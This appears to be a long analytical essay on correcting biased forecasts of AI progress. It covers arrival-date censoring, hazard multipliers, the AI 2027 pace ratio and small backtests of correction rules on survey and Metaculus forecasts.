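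The same survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, asked participants to predict the 80% time horizon at the end of the year. The median expert expected 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, METR reported a horizon of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Even though the panel had become more bullish, its median forecasts were only 0.3 to 0.4 hours above that figure, with seven months of the year left.

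### How to avoid correcting twice

The most direct remedy is to collect forecasts before anyone adjusts them. A forecaster could give one number based on the evidence about the question, then a second that allows for past errors. If the first number is 40% and past forecasts were 10 points too low, the analyst corrects it to 50% and ignores the second. De Reyck and colleagues recommend a similar separation for railways, with planners recording each allowance apart from the basic estimate. Separating the two is harder when forecasts rest on judgment, because forecasters who know they have been too low cannot easily work out what they would have said without that knowledge.

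When only the adjusted forecast is available, the analyst can ask whether the forecaster allowed for past errors, and by how much. If past forecasts were 10 points too low, a forecaster who moved from 40% to 46% has corrected 6 of those points, which leaves 4 to add. A plain "yes" is less useful, because a forecaster could give that answer after a partial adjustment like Cotra's or a complete one.

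Alternatively, an analyst can estimate the correction using only forecasts made since the bias became widely known. Their errors already reflect whatever adjustments forecasters now make, so the analyst need not estimate r. De Reyck and colleagues similarly excluded projects from before 2009, when the new costing system and uplift guidance were not yet fully in use. For AI, this leaves very little data. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) names the lack of resolved forecasts as a weakness of the whole field. The previous section's formula can be applied to an example with eight old errors, two new ones, a standard deviation of 10 points and an old bias of 10 points. In that case, discarding the old errors gives a better estimate only if forecasters have removed more than about 79% of the bias.

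Everyone who handles the forecast needs to agree on who will correct it. If a forecaster, a survey organiser and a government adviser each add 10 points for the same 10-point bias, the final number is 20 points too high. The organiser is usually best placed to make the correction, because it holds the past forecasts and outcomes and can publish the original number beside the corrected one. It also has to tell forecasters which number it will score, because those rewarded for the accuracy of their original number have a strong incentive to adjust it themselves.

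## How can forecasts of arrival dates be corrected?

Many AI forecasts give a date, such as the year AI will first write a best-selling novel or do every job. Dates are harder to correct than test scores because a question about a score resolves on a fixed day, while a question about an arrival date stays open until the milestone is reached, which could take decades or never happen.

When progress is slow, a small error in a forecast score causes a large error in the arrival date. A forecast that is 10 points too low puts the date six months too late if the score rises by 20 points a year, but five years too late if it rises by 2 points a year. The date also depends on what counts as arrival. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) requires that someone has tested the system and announced it publicly, so the answer depends partly on when someone runs the tests.

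The error in a date forecast is the number of years by which the milestone came early, so a positive error still means that progress was faster than forecast. A milestone forecast for 2030 that arrives in 2027 has an error of +3 years.

### Early arrivals distort the record

Suppose that in 2020 a forecaster gives ten milestones a median date of 2030, and that they arrive in 2022, 2024, 2026, 2028, 2029, 2031, 2032, 2034, 2036 and 2038. The forecasts have no bias, since the ten errors average zero. But an analyst who scores only the milestones that have arrived will see a bias for most of those years:

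| End of year | Milestones arrived | Their average error |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | +8 years |
| 2026 | 3 | +6 years |
| 2029 | 5 | +4.2 years |
| 2034 | 8 | +1.75 years |
| 2038 | 10 | 0 |

The seven milestones still open at the end of 2026 are censored, meaning the analyst knows only that they will arrive after that date, if at all. If a forecaster expected one of them in 2024, the error is already −2 years and may get worse. If the forecast was for 2040, the analyst cannot yet tell much about the error. A fair correction has to use both the overdue milestones and those not yet due, without guessing when they will arrive.

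### Three ways to move a date

The simplest correction shifts every date by the same number of years. A second multiplies the time remaining. If a forecaster's milestones arrive in 70% of the expected time, this correction cuts every waiting time by 30%. A third multiplies the hazard, which is the chance of arrival per unit of time, given that the milestone has not arrived yet. The table applies all three to forecasts made at the start of 2026, and its last row assumes that the hazard stays constant over time.

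| Correction | Forecast of 2028 | Forecast of 2046 |
|---|---|---|
| Three years earlier | 2025 | 2043 |
| Remaining time × 0.7 | mid-2027 | 2040 |
| Hazard × 2 | 2027 | 2036 |

The shift moves the first forecast into the past, which is impossible for a milestone that has not been reached. The other two corrections always give a date in the future. Doubling a constant hazard halves the waiting time. If the hazard instead grows in proportion to the time since the forecast, doubling it cuts the waiting time by only 29%.

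To apply a hazard multiplier to a probability, the analyst converts the probability p of arrival by some date into a cumulative hazard, the total hazard up to that date:

H = −ln(1 − p).

Multiplying H by m and converting back gives

corrected p = 1 − (1 − p)^m.

With m = 2, a 30% chance of arrival by 2030 becomes 1 − 0.7², or 51%. This equals the probability that at least one of two independent events occurs when each has a 30% chance.

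The analyst estimates the multiplier from the record:

m = milestones that have arrived / total cumulative hazard forecast.

The total includes every milestone. For one that has arrived, the forecast hazard counts up to its arrival, and for one that is still open it counts up to today. If the forecasts are right, the expected number of arrivals equals the expected total whenever the analyst looks, so early scoring does not bias the comparison. Here is an example with ten milestones:

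| Milestones | Number | Forecast chance of arrival so far | Cumulative hazard of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrived | 5 | 18% | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Still open | 5 | 26% | 0.3 | 1.5 |

Five milestones arrived when 2.5 were expected, so the multiplier is 2. Ignoring the open milestones would lower the expected number to 1.0 and raise the multiplier to 5, which would turn the 30% chance into 83%.

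With only five arrivals, however, the 95% range for the multiplier runs from about 0.8 to 4.8, so the corrected chance could be from 26% to 82%, and the forecaster may have had no bias. If one breakthrough caused several of the arrivals, the range is wider.

### Recalibrating the whole distribution

A multiplier moves all of a forecaster's dates earlier or all of them later. It cannot help someone whose median dates are right but whose ranges are too narrow. For that, the analyst can recalibrate the whole distribution, which extends the recalibration of single probabilities to every date on the forecaster's curve. The corrected chance of arrival by time t is

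G(F(t)),

where F(t) is the forecaster's stated chance and G(u) is the share of past milestones that arrived by the date to which the forecaster gave a chance of u.

Suppose 25% of past milestones arrived by the forecaster's 10% date, 50% by the median date and 75% by the 90% date. The table compares the recalibrated chances with those from a hazard multiplier of 2.

| Stated chance | Recalibrated | Hazard × 2 |
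|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 19% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 90% | 75% | 99% |

Recalibration widens the range around the same median, while the multiplier makes arrival more likely at every date. But recalibration requires the analyst to estimate a whole curve instead of one number. The analyst can use open milestones here too, with the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method for censored data, but a few early arrivals provide almost no information about the late end of the curve.

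Few forecasters state a whole distribution. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that researchers surveyed about AI gave only three year–probability pairs for each milestone. Analysts have to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Both steps require judgment, so a correction learned from the combined curve partly corrects the analysts' choices.

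### What AI researchers expected

The longest record of date forecasts comes from surveys led by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts. In 2016, 352 AI researchers gave dates for 32 milestones. According to Asterisk, 11 had arrived by June 2023, on average 2.1 years before the median forecast. This average makes the forecasts look too cautious because it leaves out at least five overdue milestones, including folding laundry and beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds. Counting the overdue milestones as late, Asterisk found six errors in each direction.

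The hazard method suggests that progress was, if anything, slower than the 2016 researchers expected. If each forecast had a constant hazard that matched its median, the 32 milestones had a total cumulative hazard of about 18 by June 2023. Eleven had arrived by then, which gives a multiplier of about 0.6, with a range of roughly 0.3 to 1.1. Leaving out the open milestones would have given 1.8 and reversed the correction. The estimate depends on subjective grading, and Asterisk's own lists are inconsistent about whether two of the milestones had arrived. Counting those two as open lowers the multiplier to 0.5.

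Grace's team repeated the questions in summer 2022, mostly with new respondents. By the following June, nine milestones had arrived before the new median dates and none had arrived late. The respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so early. Three had already been achieved before the survey, which the respondents evidently did not know or did not believe. A constant hazard implies about three arrivals, so the other six give a multiplier of 2. A hazard that grows in proportion to time implies only about 0.6 arrivals, which gives a multiplier of 10. The direction of the error is clearer than its size, but even the direction depends largely on one product, ChatGPT, which accounted for five of the six arrivals.

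The two surveys therefore need opposite corrections, although their records end on the same date. One reason may be that people choose a number of years that sounds reasonable for a hard problem, whatever the current year. Asterisk gives the example of someone who always says "six years". For a milestone that arrives in 2023, that person's forecast is one year too early if made in 2016 and five years too late if made in 2022. Between the surveys, the forecast date for the typical milestone moved three years later, about half the six-year shift that this habit would produce.

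In other survey rounds, the forecast dates moved earlier instead. Respondents to a 2019 survey, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), expected many milestones sooner than researchers had in 2016. The 2,778 researchers surveyed in 2023 by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) gave several milestones at least a 50% chance of being reached by 2028. They gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than the date in the previous year's survey.

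The wording of a question can matter more than any of these changes. In the 2016 survey, the median date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061, but it was 2138 when the question asked about every occupation instead. A correction learned from one wording could be decades wrong for the other. The researchers were also poor at predicting which milestones would come first. Asterisk puts the correlation between the expected and actual order in the 2022 survey at only 0.1 to 0.2, and applying the same shift or multiplier to every date cannot correct the order.

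### The mathematics forecast

The largest known error came from the next survey. In December 2024, the median forecast of more than 1,000 researchers was that AI would solve a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI solved one of these, the problem on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September 2026. That was about 28 years early, after 6% of the expected wait.

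No correction based on the earlier errors would have been large enough. Shifting the date by the 2.1 years from the first survey's arrivals would have given 2052. Applying the multipliers from the 2022 survey would have given about 2039 with a constant hazard and 2034 with a rising one.

Forecasters outside the survey expected more progress, but they were also surprised. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, such a problem by 2040. If the hazard was constant, that implies only about a 6% chance within the first year. Todd had given a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027.

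A fair estimate of the correction would include the survey's other questions, since people discuss this extreme case because the milestone arrived. Used alone, the case gives a multiplier of about 25. Under a constant hazard, the survey's forecast implies about a 4% chance of arrival by September 2026, and the multiplier is one arrival divided by that small hazard. The same selection problem applies to Olympiad gold in the 2022 tournament, since the Forecasting Research Institute will not score some of that tournament's other AI questions until 2030.

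The mathematics results also show that the assessment of the 2016 survey was provisional. The survey's median date for AI proving theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal was 2066. In 2023 that forecast was still unresolved and seemed unlikely to be wrong, so it barely affected the score. By October 2026, Todd reports, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, which makes that forecast about 40 years too late.

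### AI 2027 and its pace ratio

Forecasts that run ahead of events need the opposite correction. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025 and described the next few years almost month by month, so its publisher could compare its speed with reality. The AI Futures Project divides the progress that has occurred by the progress in the scenario over the same period. If this pace ratio is r,

corrected date = start + (scenario date − start) / r.

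In February 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated r at about 0.65. It averaged the 15 predictions by category so that the seven about computing power would not dominate. Counting every prediction equally instead gave a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. The speed varied between subjects, with revenue slightly ahead of the scenario and OpenAI's market valuation well behind.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the estimate had risen to between 0.7 and 0.9 by August. Some of the rise may come from their dropping older predictions about benchmarks and computing power from the list. They applied the ratio to a milestone they call the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that its developer would rather fire all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. They put its arrival in mid-2027 at a ratio of 0.75 and in early 2028 at 0.6. A milestone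 20 months into the scenario would take 27 months at a ratio of 0.75 and 33 months at 0.6.

Todd points out that *AI 2027* used modal dates, meaning the single most likely ones. Because a milestone can be delayed by far more than it can come early, the most likely date is usually earlier than the median. The scenario's ratio could therefore be below 1 even if its authors' median forecasts were unbiased, and applying that ratio to those medians could make them too late.

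The correction may also already be out of date. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used METR's assessment of Anthropic to estimate that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. By that estimate, this part of the scenario was five months ahead of schedule instead of behind. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%.

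### Company leaders' dates

Todd found that what leaders said would take six months took six to 18, which amounts to multiplying their waiting times by between 1 and 3. The multiplier depends on how arrival is defined, as one claim shows. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In October, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* treated the claim as some evidence that Amodei's predictions were too aggressive.

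By January 2026, Fortune (2026) was reporting that prominent engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer wrote any code themselves. If their experience counts as arrival, it took about ten months, 1.7 to 3.3 times as long as forecast. Some readers would date arrival later or demand evidence from the whole industry. A year after the forecast, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) judged that Amodei's main error was putting the claim too simply.

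That same January, Amodei suggested that AI might be 6 to 12 months away from doing most or all of software engineering end to end. Multiplying those times by 1 to 3 gives a range from July 2026 to January 2029. Anthropic's more ambitious forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 is still open. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave it about a 6% chance.

Records of such claims can exaggerate forecasters' optimism, the reverse of the distortion in a list of milestones. A claim that something will happen by a deadline can be marked wrong only once the deadline passes, so claims with short deadlines, which are often the boldest, fail first. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of its 11 predictions by September, one as a hit and four as misses, including Amodei's claim about code. The site also chooses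 the most prominent predictions, so its 20% success rate is a poor estimate of how reliable company leaders are in general.

### Dates forecast by AI models

AI models also tend to give dates that are too late. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, asked six models when scientific advances would become public. The advances dated from January 2024 to March 2026 and came after each model's training data ended. All six models were too late on average, with median errors from four months for Llama 3.3 to 26 months for GPT-4o. Each model would therefore need its own correction. The average can also be misleading, since one model was about 26 months late on average but only 12 months at the median.

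Part of the apparent bias comes from the choice of questions, because Wu and colleagues asked for the dates only of advances that had already happened. Suppose a well-calibrated model assigns equal probability to an advance arriving at any time in the next ten years, so its median forecast is five years. If researchers score only the advances that arrive within two years, those will have taken one year on average, and the model's forecasts will look four years too late. Subtracting four years from all its forecasts would put them in the past or far too early.

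A question about a future event avoids this problem. In April 2026 the best score on a version of the OSWorld benchmark was 79.6%, and the models predicted when it would reach 83%. The score reached that level in May, earlier than any model had predicted. But this is a single example, which Wu and colleagues chose to illustrate the pattern.

Always answering with the average date of the advances was far more accurate than any of the models. Nobody could have used that rule at the time, because it requires knowing when the advances happened, but the comparison shows how inaccurate the models' dates were and that they often clustered on a few dates. In a separate test on 100 AI advances, people given the same background material as GPT-4o gave more accurate dates than it did.

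### Can the next change in a date be predicted?

If a forecaster's dates keep getting earlier, an analyst might move the latest date earlier still instead of waiting for outcomes. But an ideal forecaster's dates should not move predictably. Someone who expects to give a higher probability next month already has a reason to give it today, so today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities they might give later.

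For example, suppose a milestone has a constant hazard and a 50% chance of arriving within ten years. It has a 6.7% chance of arriving in the first year, in which case the probability of arrival by the original date rises to 100%. Otherwise, that probability falls to 46.4%. Weighted by how likely each outcome is, the two probabilities average exactly 50%.

Median dates follow a slightly looser rule. If the milestone does not arrive in the first year, the median is still ten years away, so the date has slipped by a year. Good forecasts can therefore slide gradually towards later dates, and the three-year slide in the researcher surveys does not prove a mistake. A steady, predictable move towards earlier dates would be much harder to justify.

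Metaculus provides a test. The Decoder reported that the median date for AGI had moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 within a year. In 2023 a straight line through the past medians fell by 5.5 years for each year that passed. If that continued, the forecast date would meet the calendar on 9 October 2025, and AGI would arrive then. The medians after that were:

| Forecast made | Median date | Years remaining |
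|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | January 2032 | 7.0 |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | 5.1 |
| October 2025 | June 2033 | 7.6 |
| July 2026 | November 2030 | 4.3 |

When the predicted day came, the question was still open, and Metaculus forecasters' median date for AGI was more than seven years away, later than it had been ten months before. By July 2026 the median had moved earlier again, by more than two years. An analyst who extrapolated from the latest change at any of these points would have got the direction of the next one wrong.

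The line extended one large revision as if it were a permanent trend. The median had drifted later during 2021, then dropped sharply in 2022, which Asterisk connects to new Google and DeepMind models that April and May. A line based only on data from 2022 onwards would have put AGI's arrival on 31 October 2023, so the result also depended heavily on the starting date.

The forecast for the easier AGI question has moved more slowly. The median for Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* was December 2026 in December 2024 and September 2027 in July 2026. It slipped about nine months in 19 months, or roughly half a year per year. An ideal forecaster who assumed a constant hazard would have slipped about twice as fast, so the movement alone is no reason to correct the date.

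## Would a correction rule have improved past AI forecasts?

An analyst who extrapolated the latest move in Metaculus' AGI date would have got the next move wrong. A similar check, called a backtest, is possible for forecasts of AI test scores. It applies a correction rule to old forecasts to see whether they come closer to the outcomes. In the few cases with known outcomes, a small upward correction would usually have made the forecasts slightly more accurate, while a correction based on the best-known miss would usually have made them much less accurate. There are too few cases to show that either result would hold in future.

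### What makes a backtest fair

The analyst should write down the whole rule before looking at any test results. That includes which questions count, which scale to use, how much of the past error to apply and what to do with questions that never resolve. For example, the survey on 2025 asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of how persuasive its models were. The median probability was 40%, but OpenAI dropped the category that April, so Epoch AI left the question unresolved. The other three questions about OpenAI's ratings had an average error of +0.48. Counting the persuasion question as a "no" would have reduced the average to +0.26.

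A fair test fits the correction rule only to questions that resolved before the test forecasts were made. In 2021 the Hypermind forecasters predicted a MATH score of 12.7% for June 2022 and 21% for June 2023. The June 2022 score was 50.3%, an error of +1.94 in log-odds. Adding 1.94 to the log-odds of the second forecast raises it from 21% to 65%, close to the outcome of 69.6%, but this isn't a fair test because that forecast was made before the first question resolved. By August 2022 the forecasters had seen the June 2022 score and raised their June 2023 forecast to 64.1%. The correction would have raised this newer forecast to 92.5%, much further from the outcome.

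The analyst should also hold out whole rounds of forecasts rather than single questions, because one surprise can affect every question in a round. Suppose a new model unexpectedly raises all ten scores in one year's survey 8 points above their forecasts. If the analyst holds out one question and estimates the correction from the other nine, the 8-point correction will look perfect. But if the next year brings no surprise, the same correction will make every forecast 8 points too high.

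To score the results, the analyst needs a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters expect to do best by stating what they believe. The Brier score is proper, but the absolute difference between probability and outcome is not. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely expects a difference of 0.42 after saying 70% and only 0.30 after saying 100%. Under the Brier score, the expected penalties are 0.21 and 0.30, so saying 70% is better. If the analyst used the absolute difference, a correction could appear to help just by pushing probabilities towards 0 or 100%.

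If forecasters give ranges, the score should cover the ranges too. AI researcher Carlini (2025) asked readers for 90% ranges on 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no outcome could fall inside more than half of them. Shifting all the ranges by the same amount would not fix that.

Finally, a correction should beat both the uncorrected forecast and a simple trend, and the analyst has to choose the trend in advance as well. *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* lists gains on MMLU of 7.5 points in three months, 11.1 points in 14 months and 16.1 points in 17 months. Extended for a year from 67.5%, these rates give 97.5%, 77% and 79%. The actual score was 86.4%. Steinhardt chose a rate of 1.2 points a month beforehand, which gives about 82%.

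### How many independent errors are there?

One model release can settle many questions at once, so the number of questions overstates the evidence. If n errors have the same variance and the average correlation between them is c, they contain as much information about the bias as

n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

independent errors. Twenty questions with a correlation of 0.4 are worth 20/8.6, or 2.3 independent ones. A hundred are worth 2.46, and no number of them can be worth more than 1/c, which is 2.5. Asking four questions in each of five years is much better. If the years are independent of one another, those 20 questions are worth about nine.

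The formula requires the correlation between forecast errors, which is hard to estimate from so few rounds. Correlated benchmark scores are only weak evidence that the forecast errors are correlated too. Epoch AI notes that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld tend to correlate with scores on the other three benchmarks in its survey, perhaps because all five reflect the same underlying ability. Even so, the forecasts were too low for Cybench and too high for SWE-Bench Verified.

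The survey's four percentage scores have an average error of +0.27 in log-odds, with a standard error of 0.34 if the errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, they carry only as much information as 1.6 independent errors, and the standard error rises to 0.54. Even that is too low, because it is based on the spread between the four errors, which doesn't change when a surprise raises all four scores equally.

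*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026), which studies backtests of AI forecasters, uses a cluster bootstrap. A cluster bootstrap redraws whole groups of related questions at random, recalculates the result each time and uses the variation in results to measure uncertainty. It would not yet help much with forecasts of AI scores, because the backtest below has outcomes from only three periods, which can be redrawn in only ten different combinations.

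### A small backtest in log-odds

There appears to be no published backtest of a correction rule on questions about AI progress. The backtest below is an original illustration that uses forecasts and outcomes given earlier.

The rules use Hypermind's four errors in June 2022. In log-odds, these were +1.94 for MATH, +0.44 for MMLU, +0.12 for video recognition and −0.18 for altered images. Their average is +0.58, with a standard error of 0.47. From these values, the partial-correction formula in the first section gives a weight of 0.61 and a correction of +0.35.

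The test uses four sets of later forecasts. The first two are Hypermind's and Metaculus's forecasts of MATH and MMLU scores for June 2023. The Metaculus median for MMLU was 83%, according to a reader's comment on *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*. The third set is the survey's forecasts of four percentage scores for 2025, and the fourth is Todd's FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2026. The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) in log-odds. For a forecast of 50%, an error of 0.65 is about 16 percentage points.

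| Amount added to each forecast | Hypermind, 2023 | Metaculus, 2023 | Survey, 2025 | Todd, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.65 | 3.51 |
| MATH error (+1.94) | 1.41 | 1.93 | 1.77 | 1.57 |
| Average of all four errors (+0.58) | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 2.92 |
| 61% of that average (+0.35) | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 3.15 |

A different rule performs best in each column. Adding the MATH error more than doubles the typical error in the first three columns. It raises the survey's FrontierMath forecast from 40% to 82%, when the outcome was 40.7%. But it also raises Todd's forecast from 32% to 77%, much closer to the 94% that AI had reached by September.

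The size of the bias varies widely across the table. The average errors were +0.56 for Hypermind, +0.02 for Metaculus, +0.27 for the survey and +3.51 for Todd. None is negative, so the direction looks more stable than the size, but Todd's error is 13 times the survey's average. A correction large enough for Todd would have made the survey much less accurate.

The table can't show why the sizes differ, because the forecasters, benchmarks and lead times all changed. Todd's FrontierMath forecast is also an extreme case. It was one of two, out of five formal forecasts, that missed the stated range.

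Lead time alone can change the sign of an error. In July 2022, Metaculus forecasters expected the best score on MATH to reach 74% within a year and 88% by June 2025. The one-year forecast was too high, with an error of −0.22 in log-odds, while the three-year forecast was too low by at least 0.91, because the best score had reached 94.8% by the end of 2024, according to the Metaculus question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021). A correction learned from the one-year forecast would have lowered the three-year forecast and made it worse.

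Extending past trends did no better than the forecasters in 2023. The trends in Steinhardt's post give 85.1% for MATH and about 82% for MMLU, with a typical error of 0.69. That error is slightly larger than that of Hypermind's uncorrected forecasts and nearly three times that of Metaculus's uncorrected forecasts. For FrontierMath, there was hardly a trend to extend at the start of 2025, since the record had just jumped from 2% to 24%.

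### Does partial correction do better?

The partial correction beats no correction in three of the four columns, the best record of the three rules. This is mostly because the correction is small, since any small enough upward shift reduces the squared error when the average error is positive. Hypermind and Metaculus also forecast the same two outcomes, so their columns test separate forecasts but count as only one test of how fast AI progressed.

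Both the full and the partial averages depend on the day Google published Minerva's result. If Google had published it one day later, the four errors would have averaged −0.07, and an analyst using that average would have left the next forecasts almost unchanged. Shrinking the correction reduces the harm from such accidents of timing, but four errors are still too small a sample to rely on.

The effect of a correction also depends on when the forecast was made. The survey on 2025 was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, and the people who answered before o3 was announced had a median below 24% for FrontierMath. Adding 0.58 would have raised that to at most 36%, much closer to the outcome of 40.7%. The same correction would have raised the median of all respondents from 40%, which was almost exactly right, to 54%. A backtest should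 therefore treat the early and late answers as separate forecasts.

### Correcting each type of question separately

A pooled correction ignores differences between types of question. In June 2022 the two text benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, had an average error of +1.19, while the two image and video benchmarks averaged −0.03. In the backtest, using only the text errors to correct forecasts for later text benchmarks gives typical errors of 0.70 for Hypermind, 1.19 for Metaculus and 1.10 for the survey, all worse than no correction. It improves only Todd's forecast, whose typical error falls to 2.31. The text errors are more relevant than the pooled ones, but there are only two of them, and one is Minerva's.

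Corrections based on broader question types can carry over better, though not always. In 2023 Prieto found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores, and those in the survey on 2025 did so again, on average. But the economic indicators in Prieto's data had come in slightly below forecast. An analyst who classed AI revenue as an economic indicator and lowered the survey's $16 billion forecast would have moved it further from the actual $30.4 billion.

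*AI 2027* offers a comparison between a pooled correction and a specific one. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project put overall progress at 65% of the scenario's pace, but OpenAI's revenue was ahead, at about $20 billion a year compared with $18 billion in the scenario. Here is how each correction would have changed the scenario's revenue forecast for the leading company:

| Correction | Forecast for September 2026 |
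|---|---|
| None | $38 billion |
| Overall pace (65%) | a little over $20 billion |
| Revenue only (× 20/18) | $42 billion |
| Outcome (Anthropic) | about $65 billion |

The pooled correction moves the forecast in the wrong direction because it slows revenue along with everything else. The revenue correction moves it in the right direction but removes only about 15% of the error. This is a single example, picked after the outcome was known, so it shows how pooling can fail but not how often it does.

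Forecasts of public concern about AI may have a more lasting bias. The survey on 2025 overestimated this concern, and in August 2026 *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* called the forecast of it the biggest error in *AI 2027*, because the poll used to measure it had shown no progress toward the predicted level. Both forecasts were too high, so the benchmark correction would have made them less accurate. However, they rely on similar polls over overlapping periods, so they are not independent.

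### How hindsight affects the result

Choosing the questions after the fact can reverse the direction of the bias. *2025 in AI predictions* evaluates predictions about 2025 from the previous three years and finds that most overestimated AI progress. It notes a selection effect, since people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive AI. The survey asked everyone the same questions in advance, and its forecasts were slightly too low on average. An analyst could get an upward or a downward correction for the same year by choosing between these two sources.

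The rules for deciding an outcome can have the same effect. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* explains that the 2023 record of 69.6% on MATH came from a paper that also had a better method of choosing among the AI's candidate answers. That method raised the score by about 10 points but did not count because its training data broke the contest's rules. If it had counted, the error in Metaculus' forecast would have been about +6 points instead of −4.4.

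Even carefully worded predictions can be hard to score. In August 2026 Planned Obsolescence published Cotra's review of ten predictions for the year, which two AI models helped score. The models disagreed about whether an AI could already organise a child's birthday party, and Cotra called that prediction unclear. Another prediction, that AI would write a paper good enough for a top mathematics journal, was ambiguous because AI could do the mathematics but perhaps not explain it well enough. AI had met three of the ten milestones, or up to five if these two are counted. A grader who already believes that forecasts are too low might count both.

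Dropping old predictions can also introduce hindsight. The August estimate of *AI 2027*'s pace left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-Bench Verified, where the score had risen by less than a fifth of the predicted gain. Giving old predictions less weight is reasonable when estimating the current pace, but leaving out a bad miss also makes the scenario look more accurate. A backtest therefore needs a rule for dropping predictions that doesn't depend on how they turned out.

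Whether a correction seems to work can depend on the choice of score. Adding 0.58 to the survey's forecasts increases their typical error in log-odds from 0.65 to 0.67, but reduces their typical error in percentage points from 12.3 to 9.9. The overestimate on SWE-Bench Verified counts for more in log-odds because it was closer to 100%. Both scores are reasonable, so the analyst has to pick one beforehand.

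Trying many rules and reporting the best one is equally misleading. If four useless rules each have an even chance of beating the uncorrected forecasts in any round, and all the results are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one will win three rounds out of three. Real rules resemble one another, which lowers the figure, but an analyst can try far more than four.

### Tests on new questions

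The pace ratio for *AI 2027* is the closest published equivalent to a correction rule with repeated checks. The ratio rose between February and August, so the correction was unstable. The AI Futures Project has not compared the accuracy of its corrected and uncorrected forecasts, so the ratio is not a backtest.

Economists have compared corrected forecasts with the originals for decades, and most of their corrections failed on new data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes making forecasts on open questions, waiting for the answers and then scoring them as the gold standard. That advice is for testing AI forecasters, which may have learned the answers to old questions in training. Recorded human forecasts don't have this problem, but the analyst who designs a correction for them may already know the answers.

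The next round of outcomes is weeks away. It will come from a survey about 2026 by the AI Futures Project and AI Digest, which covered benchmarks, revenue and public opinion and closed on 25 January 2026. An analyst could have fixed a correction rule that day, using the average errors from the three earlier rounds. The correction would have been +0.47 with Hypermind's forecasts for 2023, or +0.29 with Metaculus'. But this survey would not cleanly test a rule designed now, because many of the results for 2026 are already public. Carlini's questions about 2027 and 2030 would provide a better test, provided the analyst publishes the rule before the answers are known.
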